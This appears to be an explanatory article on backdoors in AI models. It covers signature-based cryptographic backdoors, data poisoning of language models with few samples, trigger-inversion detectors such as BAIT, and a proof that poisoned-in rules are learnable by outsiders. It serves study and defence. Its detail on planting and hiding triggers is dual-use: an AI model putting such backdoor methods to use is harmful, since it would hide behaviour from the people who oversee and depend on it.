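# Backdoors in AI systems that outsiders cannot open: designs and their security limits

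## What a backdoor is and who might attack it

In computing, a backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its ordinary controls. It can be secret and malicious, or deliberate and public, like a manufacturer's procedure for restoring a lost password. In an AI system, a backdoor is a mechanism that changes the system's behaviour only in response to a special input or command. The trigger is the input, or the part of it, that activates the backdoor. The backdoor key is the secret a person needs to produce working triggers.

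Backdoors built for one party can also let in others. A 1994 US law made communications companies provide access for the authorities, and in 2024 the US government realised that China had been tapping communications through the same infrastructure for months, perhaps longer. Whether an AI system can have a backdoor that its owner can use but an outside attacker cannot depends on how the designer builds it and on what the attacker can see and interact with.

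### A loan classifier with a secret

A model is a program that learns its behaviour more from examples than from written rules. The most common kind today is the neural network, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit influences the next. Training means repeatedly adjusting the weights on a large set of examples until the outputs are right. A model that sorts its inputs into categories is called a classifier.

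Training a model takes expertise and a great deal of computing power, so many organisations hire someone else to do it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and outputs approval or refusal. The bank tests it on data kept back from the training, finds it accurate, and starts using it.

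Snoogle, however, holds a backdoor key. With the key, it can find a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, that makes the classifier approve it. It could then sell "profile-cleaning" to customers the bank would otherwise turn down.

The bank's accuracy test does not protect it against the backdoor. Triggers are so rare among ordinary applications that a random sample will almost never contain one, and on all other applications the classifier is as accurate as one without a backdoor. The bank could also alter applications slightly and watch for decisions that flip, but a flipped decision does not by itself show that Snoogle cheated. Classifiers without a backdoor also have inputs that a small, well-chosen change causes them to misclassify. Researchers call these adversarial examples, and anyone can look for them.

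A bank that downloads a finished model is no better protected than one that commissions it. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, a public repository. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the person who downloads a model cannot see how the supplier trained it and must judge it from the weights alone.

### Two kinds of key-holder

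Snoogle is a malicious supplier, but a developer may also want a backdoor for reasons it would state openly, such as emergency access to stop or correct a misbehaving system, or to inspect it after release to customers. (A shut-off command can also sit outside the model, in the software or hardware that runs it.) *Backdoor4Good* (2026) describes several such uses. A provider can embed a secret trigger so that its safety policies still apply after a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on the customer's own data). A developer can hide certain abilities until the user enters a password, or plant a trigger that produces an unusual output, which it can later use to prove that a rival's model derives from its own.

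The same mathematics supports both malicious and legitimate uses of a backdoor. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, attach one mechanism to an image classifier. A dishonest trainer can use it to force wrong labels, while the legitimate owner can use it to prove ownership, admit only authorised users, or trace which customer leaked a copy. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show with a single theorem that the secret that would let a malicious trainer manipulate the model also lets an honest trainer prove who trained it. The second result follows directly from the first.

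The two cases differ in who the outsiders are and what the key-holder needs. Snoogle wants to keep out its own client, the bank, and needs the bank never to suspect anything. A developer who announces its emergency access doesn't need that secrecy, but it does need the access to keep working and strangers to be unable to use it. A proof that nobody else can open a backdoor is therefore reassuring or alarming depending on whose backdoor it is.

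### Five levels of attacker

Papers on malicious backdoors usually call the trainer "the attacker". When the question is whether a backdoor's owner can keep others out, the attacker is instead an outsider, meaning anyone without the backdoor key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes four goals an outsider may have: detecting that a backdoor exists, eliciting a single trigger, reconstructing the whole rule that separates triggers from other inputs, and removing the behaviour without identifying the rule. A design that resists one of these attacks may still be vulnerable to another.

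What the outsider can achieve depends on access, which comes in five levels. Levels 2 to 4 each add something to the one before.

| Level | What the outsider can do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the model | An applicant who submits applications and sees the decisions |
| 2 | Also observe triggers in use | A profile-cleaning customer who has his application before and after the change |
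| 3 | Also read the weights | A bank engineer, or a thief with a copy of the model file |
| 4 | Also alter the weights or the software that runs them | An administrator of the bank's servers |
| 5 | Steal the key | An intruder in Snoogle's own systems |

Attackers at levels 1 and 2 have black-box access, which means they see only the model's inputs and outputs. Attackers at level 3 and above have white-box access, which means they see the full description of the model, including its weights. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* links this distinction to the two reasons for outsourcing. A company with no machine-learning experts hands over its data, accepts the model it gets back and tests it from the outside. A company that has the experts but lacks the computers specifies the architecture and training procedure, then examines the weights on delivery.

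Sources use "black-box" and "white-box" slightly differently. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), applies the terms to what an attacker knows. It counts knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access and places a range of gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the terms only to the person searching for a backdoor, not to the trainer who plants it. NIST also lists what attackers of predictive models can control. The list includes query access, control of the model and control of the source code, and the last two together make up level 4. It does not include observing someone else's triggers, which matters a great deal for backdoors because some designs withstand years of study by an outsider but fail the first time an outsider sees the backdoor used.

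The problem changes at the last two levels, where the attacker is either an administrator who can rewrite the weights or someone who has stolen the key. The administrator doesn't need Snoogle's backdoor, because he could install a different classifier. The owner's concern is whether the backdoor will still be there when it is needed. Someone who steals the key can use the backdoor just as the rightful key-holder can, and no mathematical test can distinguish between them.

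### Shared secrets and key pairs

The simplest way to control access is with a shared secret, such as a password. The person who gives the password and the person who checks it both know it, so each could impersonate the other. A backdoor that responds to a fixed phrase works the same way, with the model checking the phrase. The model must therefore contain whatever recognises the phrase, and an outsider at level 3 can try to extract it. Kaneko proves that this extraction succeeds, given enough examples of triggers, for one large family of backdoors, those in which the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples.

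A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to carry out but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A careful website runs each password through such a function and stores only the result, so a thief who copies the file cannot use it to log in. A backdoor can protect its secret in the same way, so that reading the weights does not reveal it. However, the key-holder must still present the secret itself to use the backdoor, and anyone who sees it can reuse it.

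Public-key cryptography removes that weakness by using two keys. The owner generates a private signing key, which stays secret, and a public verification key, which anyone can have. The owner uses the signing key to compute a digital signature for a message, which is a string of bits specific to that message. Anyone with the verification key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the signing key. In the standard definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use, a forger cannot feasibly sign a new message even after obtaining valid signatures on many messages of his own choosing.

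This is nearly ideal for a backdoor because the model needs only the verification key, so an outsider who reads every weight learns how to check a trigger but not how to make one. In the loan example, Snoogle would hide a signature in the less noticeable digits of the application. Small inputs may not have room for one. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the input must be longer than the security parameter, which sets how hard forgery is. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, which is hard to hide in a form with five fields but easy to hide in a photograph.

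Any design built on signatures shares their limits. A signature does not hide that the model contains a signature checker. An old signed message stays valid, so an outsider can resend it unless something else prevents this. Signatures also do not stop an administrator from deleting the checker, and they offer no protection once the signing key is stolen.

### What "computationally infeasible" means

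Forgery is always possible in principle, because a forger could try every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion each second would need roughly ten trillion years to try them all. More generally, cryptographers call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. They call a task computationally infeasible if, as the key grows, every efficient algorithm's chance of success shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length.

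No design can lock out an adversary with unlimited time, so the restriction to efficient outsiders is unavoidable. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that such an adversary would find the secret by exhaustive search, leaving the owner of a backdoor of their kind with no advantage. Their backdoor is invisible even to this adversary, in the sense that the backdoored and honest models follow almost the same probability distribution, but he can search for the secret without knowing whether one exists.

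These guarantees are also conditional, since nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A security proof in this field shows that anyone who broke the design could also solve some problem that specialists have long failed to solve, so the strength of the guarantee depends on which problem it is. Signatures require only that one-way functions exist. If they did not, the loan classifier's guarantees would fail, and so would most of modern cryptography. Other designs depend on more specific assumptions. The one from Choudhary and colleagues relies on the difficulty of Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that otherwise random data vary slightly more along one unknown direction, which involves only a few of the data's many coordinates. That assumption has serious support, but it is narrower than the assumption that one-way functions exist.

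### Four properties, and how they come apart

Researchers judge designs by four properties.

- A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The claim is incomplete without the kind of access: a bank that only runs the classifier may be unable to detect what an engineer would notice on opening the file.
- It is unforgeable if no outsider can efficiently produce a working trigger.
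- It is non-replicable if seeing working triggers does not help an outsider to make new ones. Sending the same trigger again does not count as making a new one, so a Snoogle customer who resubmits his cleaned application word for word breaks no guarantee. The definition is also comparative. It allows for the adversarial examples that an outsider could have found anyway, and requires only that seeing triggers should not make finding them any easier.
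- It is persistent if it still works after someone trains the model further or modifies it in some other way. Here too the kind of modification matters. Goldwasser and colleagues prove persistence against gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that ordinary training uses. That covers a bank that updates its classifier on this year's loans. It does not cover one that cuts part of the network out.

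Being well hidden and being secure are different properties of a backdoor. In its plain form, the signature backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues is a separate component that runs beside the classifier, so an engineer who inspects the model may well see it. The engineer still cannot open the backdoor, even after observing a thousand triggers.

Their second design has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Snoogle trains a simple kind of network exactly as the bank specified and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Under a standard assumption, no efficient test can find the tampering, even with access to all the weights. But the key-holder activates the backdoor by adding the same secret quantity to any input, so a customer can recover the key by subtracting his original application from the cleaned one. The key may also give its holder little advantage. Bogdanov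 and colleagues define backdoor strength as how much better the key-holder can manipulate a model than the best efficient outsider can, and they report a value below 1 for this design. An outsider without the key can do at least as well, so the backdoor is undetectable but not unforgeable in any useful sense.

A backdoor can also fail on both counts. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a preliminary design that opens when a set of simple yes-or-no sums over the input all match a secret pattern. With 2,048 sums, a given application matches by accident with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, so an applicant at level 1 will almost certainly never open it by chance. But anyone who reads the network can see the mechanism and use it, and anyone who collects enough triggers can use it too.

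In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with white-box access. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) achieves both properties by different means. A single secret value activates its basic backdoor, and anyone who sees that value once can reuse it. Requiring a signature as well prevents this copying. The construction hides the mechanism by scrambling the whole network with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues object that obfuscation is far from practical, and that the honest models used for comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits, which no ordinary training procedure would produce.

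## Backdoors trained in through examples

The simplest way to give a model a backdoor is to add training examples that pair inputs containing the trigger with the response the trigger should produce, then train the model as usual. This requires no cryptography. Researchers call it data poisoning, and they usually mean that an intruder adds examples to someone else's data, but a developer can use the same method to put a backdoor in its own model.

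### From a sticky note to a writing style

An early demonstration, *BadNets* (2017), used a traffic-sign classifier that read ordinary signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a Post-it note on it for a speed-limit sign. Standard accuracy tests did not reveal the backdoor, and the network had the same structure as one without a backdoor. When users adapted a backdoored network to a new task, the backdoor still caused a significant drop in accuracy.

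Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, learn triggers in much the same way. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues divide the error that training reduces into the model's error in predicting normal responses to normal prompts and its error in predicting the planted response when the trigger is present. Making both errors small produces a model that behaves normally until the trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

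*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for that instruction inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (roughly, weights). These models switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The study found separate internal features for detecting the trigger and for tracking the output language. Suppressing some features stopped the switch, and activating others caused it without the trigger. An outsider at level 4, who can interfere with the model's computation, may therefore not need the key.

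A trigger can be a condition or pattern as well as a word. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used conditions such as the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone. Other researchers have used sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns in word choice. An unlimited number of inputs can satisfy rules like these, so a defender cannot block them all by blocking each one he sees.

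Trained-in backdoors also often respond to inexact versions of their triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a short trigger in several models and then tested random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model often responded to three or more tokens, while a third model's backdoor was harder to activate with partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words chosen as alternatives to the planted trigger could also elicit harmful responses.

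Training can make a backdoor respond more precisely to its trigger. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reduced false activations by adding "negative" examples, which teach the model to ignore partial triggers. But the trainer can only measure that precision, because training, unlike a conventional password check, does not guarantee that every wrong password will be rejected.

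### How few examples are enough

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* found that matching the results on a smaller model required poisoning at least 5% of the fine-tuning data for a model with 13 billion parameters and at least 10% for one with 30 billion. This once gave researchers reason to think that larger models would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a trigger that made the models produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more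 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. For a similar attack, *BackdoorLLM* (2024) reported a success rate of 82.71% with 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples and 87.88% with 400.

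These results cover simple behaviours in models much smaller than today's leading systems. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Planting a backdoor this way takes little effort, but an owner cannot yet count on it to last.

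### Searching for the trigger

An outsider who can read the weights may be able to find the trigger without seeing anyone use it, by searching for an input that produces the suspicious behaviour. This search is called trigger inversion. One of the first methods, Neural Cleanse, works on image classifiers. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains that Neural Cleanse calculates the smallest change that would make the model assign every image to a given category, and repeats this for each category. If one category needs an abnormally small change, that change probably resembles the trigger. The defender can then add it to correctly labelled images and retrain the model to ignore it.

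TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme, compared methods of finding backdoors over several years. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions. They also found that models can pick up similar weaknesses by accident, so a successful search does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. They regard finding backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

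Text is harder to search for triggers than images because a program cannot adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. The searcher also doesn't know the planted response. A classifier has only a few possible outputs to test, but Shen and colleagues calculate that a seven-token response from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹.

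Their method, BAIT, therefore searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. Once a backdoored model has produced the first token of that response, it tends to complete it whatever the prompt. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token and looks for a continuation that is unusually likely across many prompts. On 153 models, it scored an average of 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of backdoored from clean models. Five competing methods averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, but it does not find the trigger that opens the backdoor.

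Bullwinkel and colleagues recover the trigger by exploiting memorisation. When they gave poisoned models only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, the models often reproduced their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Their scanner collects 510 such outputs, picks out recurring strings, and tests which ones affect the model as triggers do. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models.

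*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most accurate reconstruction of a multi-word trigger. The team studied language models that classify text, some of which had the trigger "Tell me seriously". A search can miss such a trigger because ordinary words like "captivating" also push a film review towards "positive". Their method penalises candidates that affect the network's internal activity in the same way as ordinary positive words. In one small model, this moved "seriously" from 830th to second place among the candidates.

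Li and colleagues then tested two sets of ten 4-billion-parameter models, poisoned in different ways. Each set had 30 trigger tokens, three per model, and the method recovered 25 in one set and all 30 in the other. No earlier method found more than 8. But the search is slow, taking about 23 hours on one processor for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It also missed the trigger "fabulous magnificent" in all ten models that had it, although other positive words often activated that backdoor too.

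Triggers defined by meaning are still hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation approach on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered meaning-based triggers in toy models when they already knew the planted behaviour, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

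### Why installing a rule means learning it

These searches failed, which leaves open the possibility that a cleverly chosen rule could defeat every efficient search. Kaneko shows that poisoning cannot produce a rule that the key-holder can use but outsiders cannot learn from examples.

The proof represents the rule as a function V, called a verifier, that outputs 1 for every trigger and 0 for every other input. For a password backdoor, V(x) = 1 exactly when the input x contains the password. The key-holder has installed V successfully if the model fails to give the planted response to at most a small fraction ε₁ of triggers and gives it to at most a small fraction ε₀ of other inputs. The second limit rules out a model that gives the planted response to every input.

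Kaneko calls a training procedure poisoning-based if V affects it only through labels. The trainer has a sample S of inputs, each labeled V(x), and chooses everything else, including the starting weights and the random numbers used in training, without reference to V. The inputs in S must come from the same distribution as the inputs the trainer later uses to judge success.

The backdoor gives the key-holder a cryptographic advantage only if he can install the rule V efficiently and no efficient outsider can reconstruct V from labelled examples to within a fixed error rate, except with negligible probability. This is a weak requirement by cryptographic standards, since even a rough copy of the rule counts as a success for the outsider. Ruling out this advantage therefore rules out stronger ones.

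Kaneko's central lemma is that any efficient poisoning procedure that installs V is also an efficient way to learn V. The proof has three steps.

1. Run the training procedure on the sample S to get the model Train(S).
2. Define a new function h(x), which is 1 if this model gives the planted response to x and 0 if it does not. This function is efficient to compute and depends on V only through the labelled sample.
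3. Compare h with V. They differ only when the model misses a trigger or responds to something that is not one, so the overall error rate is at most ε₁ × Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ × Pr[V(x) = 0], which cannot exceed the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

For example, a backdoor that misses 5% of triggers and responds to 1% of other inputs can be used as a test for triggers that is wrong at most 5% of the time.

If V is efficiently learnable, an outsider with as many labelled examples as the key-holder used can run the same training procedure and get a copy of the rule. If V is not efficiently learnable, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because any procedure that did would be an efficient way to learn V. Poisoning needs only a small number of examples, which is convenient for the key-holder but also a weakness, because an outsider needs no more than that to copy the rule.

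Adding a secret key does not help. If the key-holder types the key into the prompt, anyone who can see the prompt can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the lemma applies. Kaneko assumes that the outsider can read the weights, but this proof does not need that assumption. The outsider needs only the labelled examples and the training procedure, which Kaneko treats as public, following the cryptographic convention that only the key is secret.

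### Experiments on two secret rules

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In every test, the rule multiplied each number in the list by a secret number, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024, and counted the list as a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more.

In the easy version, one secret number was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 secret numbers were random. Recovering them is a version of Learning With Rounding, a problem that cryptographers rely on for security when the lists are long enough.

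The key-holder fine-tuned each model to give a planted response to triggers. The outsider fine-tuned another copy of the original model to answer whether an input was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | One secret position: key-holder | One secret position: outsider | 16 secret numbers: key-holder | 16 secret numbers: outsider |
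|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The key was secret in both versions, but the backdoor worked only in the version whose rule an outsider could also learn. With the hard rule, the models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly by memorising individual cases. They had not learned the rule, so the key-holder could not make new triggers that worked reliably.

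The hard version has only 16 numbers, too few to be secure by cryptographic standards. Kaneko relies instead on the rule being hard to learn with gradient-based training, the method both sides used. A better algorithm might recover the secret numbers, but they would be of little use with a model that never learned the rule.

A second experiment used triggers made of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the input. Kaneko tried six sample sizes, from 30 to 10,000, and recorded the smallest at which the key-holder's error fell to 5% and the smallest at which the outsider's did. For every number of strings, the two typical sizes were either the same or neighbors among the six tested.

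The third experiment used backdoors from earlier research. Averaged across the four models, the key-holder reached 86% and the outsider 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words. Earlier researchers had designed these triggers to escape particular detectors, but their designs gave no protection against an outsider with labelled examples.

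### What the theorem does not cover

The main condition is that the outsider has labelled examples of triggers. A key-holder who uses the backdoor rarely and privately may never provide any, and the theorem does not cover how hard they are to get by other means. Kaneko tested this for the triggers made of several strings, using Piccolo, an older trigger-inversion program, to suggest likely triggers and the backdoored model to label them. For one or two strings, the outsider needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, the outsider needed about one step more, and for ten, the outsider usually failed within the 10,000-example limit. So reading the weights can make up for never having seen a trigger, but only when the rule is fairly simple.

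The theorem also covers only secrets that enter through labels. It does not apply if the trainer writes a secret directly into the weights, manipulates the random numbers used in training, has the model consult an outside service, or uses the secret to optimise training inputs. Souly and colleagues mention an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues that optimises prompts so that a model learns to respond to a trigger that never appears in its training data. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these other routes, and that no known poisoning attack has used them to achieve cryptographic security.

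Kaneko's outsider ends up with an accurate test for triggers, but recognising a trigger is different from producing one. If the trigger is a word or a writing style, the test is nearly as good as the key, because he can write candidates until one passes. The test is not enough to forge a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the key-holder can make. The theorem therefore limits how well a rule trained in through poisoned examples can be hidden, but does not by itself prove that triggers for every such rule can be forged. However, nobody has shown that a language model can learn to check signatures from labelled examples, and the signature backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues is built into the model directly.

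### A password in a log file

Suppose a developer trains a model to enter a maintenance mode when a prompt contains a password of 20 random letters and digits. (Models that hide abilities behind a password work similarly.) Each character has 62 possible values, so there are about 7 × 10³⁵ passwords, and trying them all at a billion guesses per second would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ years.

That calculation assumes the model checks the whole password. If it had learned to respond to the first four characters alone, an outsider making a thousand queries per second could try all 14.8 million possibilities in about four hours. The developer can test for this kind of shortcut but cannot prove that none exists.

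Suppose the model does check every character, and one of the developer's engineers uses the password once to fix a customer's problem. The customer's server logs the prompt and the response, so the log contains the whole password, even if it is 200 characters long. A contractor who later reads the log sees an odd string followed by maintenance output, pastes the string into his own prompt, and gains access. If he is unsure which part of the prompt matters, he can remove pieces until the response changes.

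The model cannot cancel the password after one use, because using a model does not change its weights. The developer could train in a new password, but every copy that customers already have would still accept the old one.

A rule with many different triggers would not reveal the whole secret at once, but an outsider could soon work it out from examples. For Kaneko's rule with one secret position out of 16, each labelled list eliminates about half of the remaining wrong positions, so an outsider who knew the form of the rule would usually have only the right one left after ten lists. The key-holder could not prevent this by choosing a rule too complicated to learn from examples, because he could not train such a rule into the model.

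Backdoors trained in through examples fail at level 2, where the outsider can observe triggers in use, because he can copy a fixed password after seeing it used once. To learn a more complicated rule, he needs no more labelled examples than the key-holder used. At level 3, an outsider can sometimes recover a fixed password from the weights without ever seeing it used.

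## Backdoors opened by a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues based their first main construction on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the key holder can make. The construction works with any trained classifier and requires no poisoned examples or access to the training data.

### A verifier beside the classifier

The trainer starts with an ordinary classifier h and generates a signing key sk and a verification key vk. He then chooses how to split every input x into three parts, (w, y, σ). The part σ is the n bits where a signature would go, y is a single bit giving the desired output, and w is everything else. In an ordinary input, σ is whatever bits are in those positions.

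The backdoored model h̃ runs two calculations side by side. The classifier computes h(x) as before, while a second component, the verifier, checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and y together. A switch at the end then selects the output:

- h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts
- h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) if it does not

Setting y to 0 therefore forces an output of +1, and setting it to 1 forces −1. To make a trigger, the key-holder takes any input, sets y, signs w and y with sk, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

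The model contains vk but not sk, so a bank engineer who reads every weight can recognise triggers but cannot make them.

### The loan example in bits

Suppose the bank's form includes a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of the applicant, with three colour values per pixel. That makes 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Snoogle uses Ed25519, a common signature scheme with 512-bit signatures. It reserves the lowest bit of 512 colour values for the signature and the lowest bit of one more for y. Changing the lowest bit moves a colour value by only 1, which nobody can see. About half of the bits will already be right by chance, so they won't need changing.

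The signed part w contains the name, age, income, address, loan amount and all the other bits of the photograph. When a customer pays for profile-cleaning, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs, and returns the altered photograph. The customer can't pass the signature on to a neighbour or raise the loan amount by even a dollar, because changing the name or the amount changes the signed message, and the verifier then rejects the signature.

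An applicant without the key could fill the 512 positions at random. For any one message, Ed25519 accepts about 2²⁵² of the 2⁵¹² possible strings, so a random string passes with probability of about 2⁻²⁶⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹. Someone who submitted a million applications a second for a century would have a chance of success of about 2 × 10⁻⁶³.

A better attack is to calculate the signing key from the verification key, which takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps with the best methods known for ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could do it far faster. Some signature schemes are designed to resist quantum computers, but their signatures are longer. Dilithium2 signatures, for example, are 2,420 bytes long and would take up about 13% of the lowest bits in the photograph.

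### Why testing does not find it

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, (Backdoor, Activate). Backdoor trains on the same data as the honest procedure, Train, and returns a model h̃ and a backdoor key, which is sk in the signature design. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ that is within a fixed distance γ of x and makes the model give the opposite answer. If the model outputs a score between −1 and 1 instead of a yes or no, Activate also takes a target of −1 or 1, and in the signature design, the model's score on x′ equals that target exactly.

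The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester A that can only query the model behaves noticeably differently with the two kinds of model. Formally, the difference

|Pr[A outputs 1 when querying h̃] − Pr[A outputs 1 when querying h]|

must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of n, the security parameter.

The proof shows that a tester able to tell the two models apart could be used to forge signatures. The models answer every query identically unless the query contains a valid signature. Suppose that, after a million queries, a tester's verdicts on the two models differ by one percentage point. Then in at least 1% of runs, one of the queries must contain a valid signature. A forger could run the same tester, check each query with vk, and pick out the valid signature. Since nobody can feasibly forge signatures, no such tester exists.

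Similarly, someone who reads the whole model cannot find any input on which h̃ and h disagree, because that input would contain a forged signature.

The definition assumes that the tester has never seen a trigger. A bank that obtains one cleaned application is in a stronger position. If it changes any one of the 512 signature bits, the approval disappears. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, suggest a test based on this fragility, which compares the model's answer on a suspicious input with its answers on inputs very close to it. (Vaikuntanathan is one of the four inventors of the signature design.)

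### Why seeing triggers does not help

Non-replicability protects the backdoor against an outsider who has both the weights and a collection of triggers. Its definition compares a real experiment with an ideal one. The outsider receives the full model h̃ in both, but only in the real experiment may he ask the key-holder to turn inputs he chooses into triggers. In either experiment, he succeeds if he produces two nearby inputs, x\* and x̃\*, that the model classifies differently. In the real experiment, x̃\* must not be one of the triggers he received.

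The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient outsider in the real experiment, there is an efficient outsider in the ideal experiment who does almost as well:

Pr[success in the real experiment] − Pr[success in the ideal experiment] ≤ a negligible amount

The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose an outsider has collected a thousand triggers and then finds a new input x̃\* that the model misclassifies. This input cannot contain a valid signature. If it did, he would have signed a new message or found a second valid signature for an old one, and the signature scheme must prevent both. (Cryptographers call this stronger requirement strong unforgeability.)
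2. The model's answer on x̃\* must therefore come from the original classifier h. The outsider has found an ordinary adversarial example.
3. An outsider without triggers could have found one just as well. He generates his own pair of keys, puts his own verification key into a copy of the model, and runs the first outsider's method on that copy. Whenever the method asks for a trigger, he signs one himself. The adversarial example he ends up with does not rely on a signature, so it also works on the original model.

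The key swap in the third step happens only in a private copy, but an administrator who made the same swap on the bank's live server would take over the backdoor.

The definition excludes triggers the outsider has already received. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that without this rule, he could pair a trigger he had bought with another ordinary application close to it and claim a new success.

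### Replaying an old trigger

A signed message stays valid for as long as the verifier uses the same key. In the loan example, a customer who keeps his cleaned application can submit it again next year and get the same approval. A clerk who finds it in the bank's files can also submit it, but only in that customer's name. The signature covers the applicant's name and the amount, which limits the damage from reuse.

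Backdoors that respond to a short command are more exposed. If the developer whose maintenance password ended up in a customer's log had instead used the signed message "maintenance", anyone who read the log could copy that signed message and send it to every copy of the model with the same verification key. They could not sign a different command, but the signature would protect this one no better than the password did.

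To prevent replay, the signed message has to include something that expires, and the system has to be able to check whether it has expired. The model cannot do this alone, because its weights do not change in use and it has no clock, so the software around it has to supply the missing information. For example, the software could add today's date to each input, and the verifier would accept only messages signed for that date, although an outsider could still replay a command until midnight.

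To prevent replay, each signed message can include a number, and the software can store the highest number it has accepted and reject any message whose number is not higher. But each server keeps its own count, so a message used on one server may still work on another unless it also specifies the intended server. The software could instead generate a random number for the key-holder to sign, which stops replay but requires the key-holder to be online at the time.

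All of these checks depend on software that an attacker at level 4 controls. An administrator who turns back the clock or resets the counter can make an old command valid again.

Snoogle can't ask the bank to install a counter because the backdoor is secret, but it might not need one. If the bank's own system stamps each application with the date and passes the date to the classifier, the date becomes part of w. An application resubmitted on another day is then a different message, so the old signature fails.

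### What the weights reveal

A signature verifier normally runs as a conventional program, so the trainer has to rebuild it from the parts of a neural network. One simple part is the perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. Lowering the threshold to 1 gives OR. Enough perceptrons together can reproduce any digital circuit, including a signature verifier.

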